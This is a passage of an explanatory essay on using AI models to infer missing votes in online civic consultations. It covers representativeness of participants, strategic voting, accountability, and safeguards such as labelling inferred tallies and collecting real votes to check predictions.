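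One of their experiments supports the worry about bias. When they prompted Claude, Anthropic's language model, to cast its own votes on the Bowling Green statements, its votes were significantly closer to those of the more socially progressive of the two opinion groups. This doesn't show that predictions for individual residents are biased in the same direction, but any such bias would probably be largest for residents who have cast few votes.

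It is hard to distinguish amplifying people's input from replacing it. Someone who casts seven votes in a consultation with 2,160 statements has taken part, but the model guesses the other 99.7% of their row in the vote matrix.

Jang and colleagues tested full replacement by taking the AI agents from their Korean nuclear poll experiment through stages similar to the real panel's. In the real panel, support for resuming construction rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after participants studied the issue, and was 59.2% after three days of deliberation. Reading about the issue lowered support among the agents in five of the six models. After discussion, most agents in each of the six models favored halting construction, whereas the real panel recommended resuming it.

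Agents that could not see one another's arguments ended up within nine points of those that could, so seeing the arguments made little difference to the outcome. The agents had only five facts about each respondent and no voting history, so these results don't rule out better predictions for someone who has cast many votes.

### What better accuracy could not fix

Some objections would no longer apply if a model predicted every missing vote correctly. There would be no errors to fall more heavily on some groups, and the model would not mispredict the votes of a resident who wants both legal marijuana and tighter immigration limits.

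Current systems are far from representing each user distinctly. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average cosine similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues also found that agents with longer notes on their users did not write more distinctive opinions. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Text embeddings also partly measure wording, so the agents' positions may have differed more than their prose.

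Low and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Jarrett and colleagues that counts an AI representative as faithful if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with the person it represents present. A perfect model would pass this test even if the person had never agreed to be counted. A platform can solve that problem by asking permission.

A person or an organisation must also be accountable for an inferred vote. An organiser can take responsibility for publishing the estimate, but nobody can ask an absent participant to explain a vote they never cast. Lequeu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it outside the scope of their benchmark.

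Other objections concern the effect on the participant. Reading other people's statements might change someone's mind, and a prediction based on their earlier votes leaves out that experience. DemocracyNext's *Deliberative Muscles & AI* describes self-reflection as a muscle that deliberation exercises. It classes agents that represent people in simulated deliberations as a "competitive" use of AI, and prompts that help people examine their own values as "complementary". People also seem to value taking part for its own sake, since most participants in Prabhu's experiment would rather have deliberated themselves than sent an agent.

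### A sample that does not match the public

Completing a vote matrix predicts missing votes only for people who took part. Suppose a group makes up 40% of a town but only 10% of participants, and a statement is supported by 20% of the group and 80% of everyone else. Even if the model predicts every missing vote correctly, the completed matrix will show 74% support, while support in the town is 56%.

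According to Revel and Pénigaud, polls, Polis, Remesh and the Habermas Machine all rely on the microcosm hypothesis, the assumption that a sample mirrors the public. Pollsters try to satisfy it by sampling at random and giving more weight to groups that rarely respond. An open consultation has no random sample, and none of the seven Polis datasets that Lequeu and colleagues used includes the demographic data needed for reweighting. Recruiting people carefully helps, but typically only 8% to 13% of those invited to a citizens' assembly accept.

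Predicting missing votes can make it harder to notice how few people took part. About 2,000 of Bowling Green's 65,000 residents joined its consultation, a high turnout for such an exercise. They cast 226,136 votes, and filling in every missing vote would bring the total to 1.8 million. That total would still come from 3% of the residents, even though it looks like stronger evidence about the town.

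Lequeu and colleagues say that inferring votes can only complement consultations whose design already ensures broad and representative participation. Many open consultations would not meet that condition.

### Voting to influence the model

Extrapolation gives each vote more influence, which may encourage people to vote strategically. Someone who casts 20 votes in a consultation with 1,000 statements leaves 980 blanks, so the model predicts 49 votes for each one cast. If that person exaggerates their views, the predictions may be exaggerated too. The model also learns from everyone's votes, so a coordinated group could shift the predictions for other people.

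Small and colleagues warn that participants could also write many similar statements to entrench a divisive issue on the Polis map and crowd out new ideas. They suggest giving less weight to statements that resemble many others.

Rules that reward agreement across groups also have a weakness, because they can favor views that very few people hold. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats who are completely divided, except that one member of each party agrees on a couple of issues. If a rule ranks statements by the lower of the two parties' approval rates, a view with 1% support in each party beats one that every Republican and no Democrat supports. Two people could coordinate to produce the same result.

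Tessler and colleagues point out that adding up the strength of people's preferences may reward those who overstate them. The Habermas Machine avoids this problem by using rankings, although people can also rank tactically.

These arguments are about what could happen, and there is little evidence on how often it does. X looks for cliques of raters on Community Notes, but there appears to be no published experiment testing whether people vote differently when told that a model will extrapolate from their votes. A platform could run one by telling a random half of its new users about the extrapolation and comparing their votes with the other half's.

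The same test could show whether people leave sooner when they know about the model. Small and colleagues suggest showing participants how well the system can already place them, but they worry that an overconfident model would encourage people to leave early.

### From the next statement to a binding decision

Using predicted votes to choose which statement a participant sees next carries little risk, because the participant's real vote soon replaces the prediction. Small and colleagues suggest favouring statements for which the model is least certain of the person's vote. Blair and colleagues also endorse using embeddings to choose which comments to show and to form discussion groups with a suitable level of disagreement.

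But this use can lead to a riskier one. At any given moment, Polis gives every participant the same chance of seeing a particular statement, because showing it more often to one opinion group would skew the vote totals. Small and colleagues would relax this rule if predicted votes could correct the totals. The platform would then depend on predictions to interpret its results.

Errors in a summary matter more because officials may act on it without knowing which parts came from a model. Blair and colleagues support using embeddings to choose a representative set of comments and to check whether an AI-written statement represents its intended group. Readers can at least judge the chosen comments for themselves, which they can't do with an approval rate based mostly on predicted votes.

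Rules for an AI system affect all its users, who can't vote the developer out. Revel and Pénigaud mention a proposal to align AI systems with the outcomes of simulated citizens' assemblies, but the Korean results suggest that a simulated assembly could reach the opposite conclusion from a real one.

The Habermas Machine uses predicted rankings more safely. It runs what Tessler and colleagues call a simulated election, but only to select the drafts that participants then rank themselves. A developer could use predictions the same way to cut hundreds of proposed rules to a shortlist, then ask people to vote on it. Adding a few randomly chosen proposals to the shortlist would help show whether the predictions had excluded rules that people like.

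Revel and Pénigaud, like Blair and colleagues, rule out basing binding decisions on predicted preferences. Revel and Pénigaud also warn that even if the predictions were only advisory, leaders could use them to justify decisions they had already made, and attackers could tamper with the system to steer the outcome.

### Labels, corrections and real votes

Small and colleagues suggest publishing recorded and inferred tallies side by side, showing margins of error, or reporting inferred tallies only for statements where the model is confident. They also suggest including only participants whose votes the model can predict with confidence. This last option could backfire because it would probably leave out people with unusual combinations of views.

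Habermolt lets users inspect, edit or withdraw anything their agent has produced, and the software recalculates the result after each edit. It also sends each user a weekly email highlighting the action most likely to misrepresent them. A language model chooses this action by comparing the agent's recent activity with the agent's notes on the user, so it can easily miss a mistake in the notes. The agents have written an average of about 15 opinions each, and users who check only the highlighted action may leave many of these unread.

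As a simpler check, a consultation platform could ask participants, before they leave, to vote on five randomly chosen statements they hadn't voted on. It would show them the model's predictions only afterward, so that the predictions couldn't influence their answers. The answers would replace inferred votes with real ones and help measure the model's accuracy on missing votes, which ordinary held-out votes can't measure.
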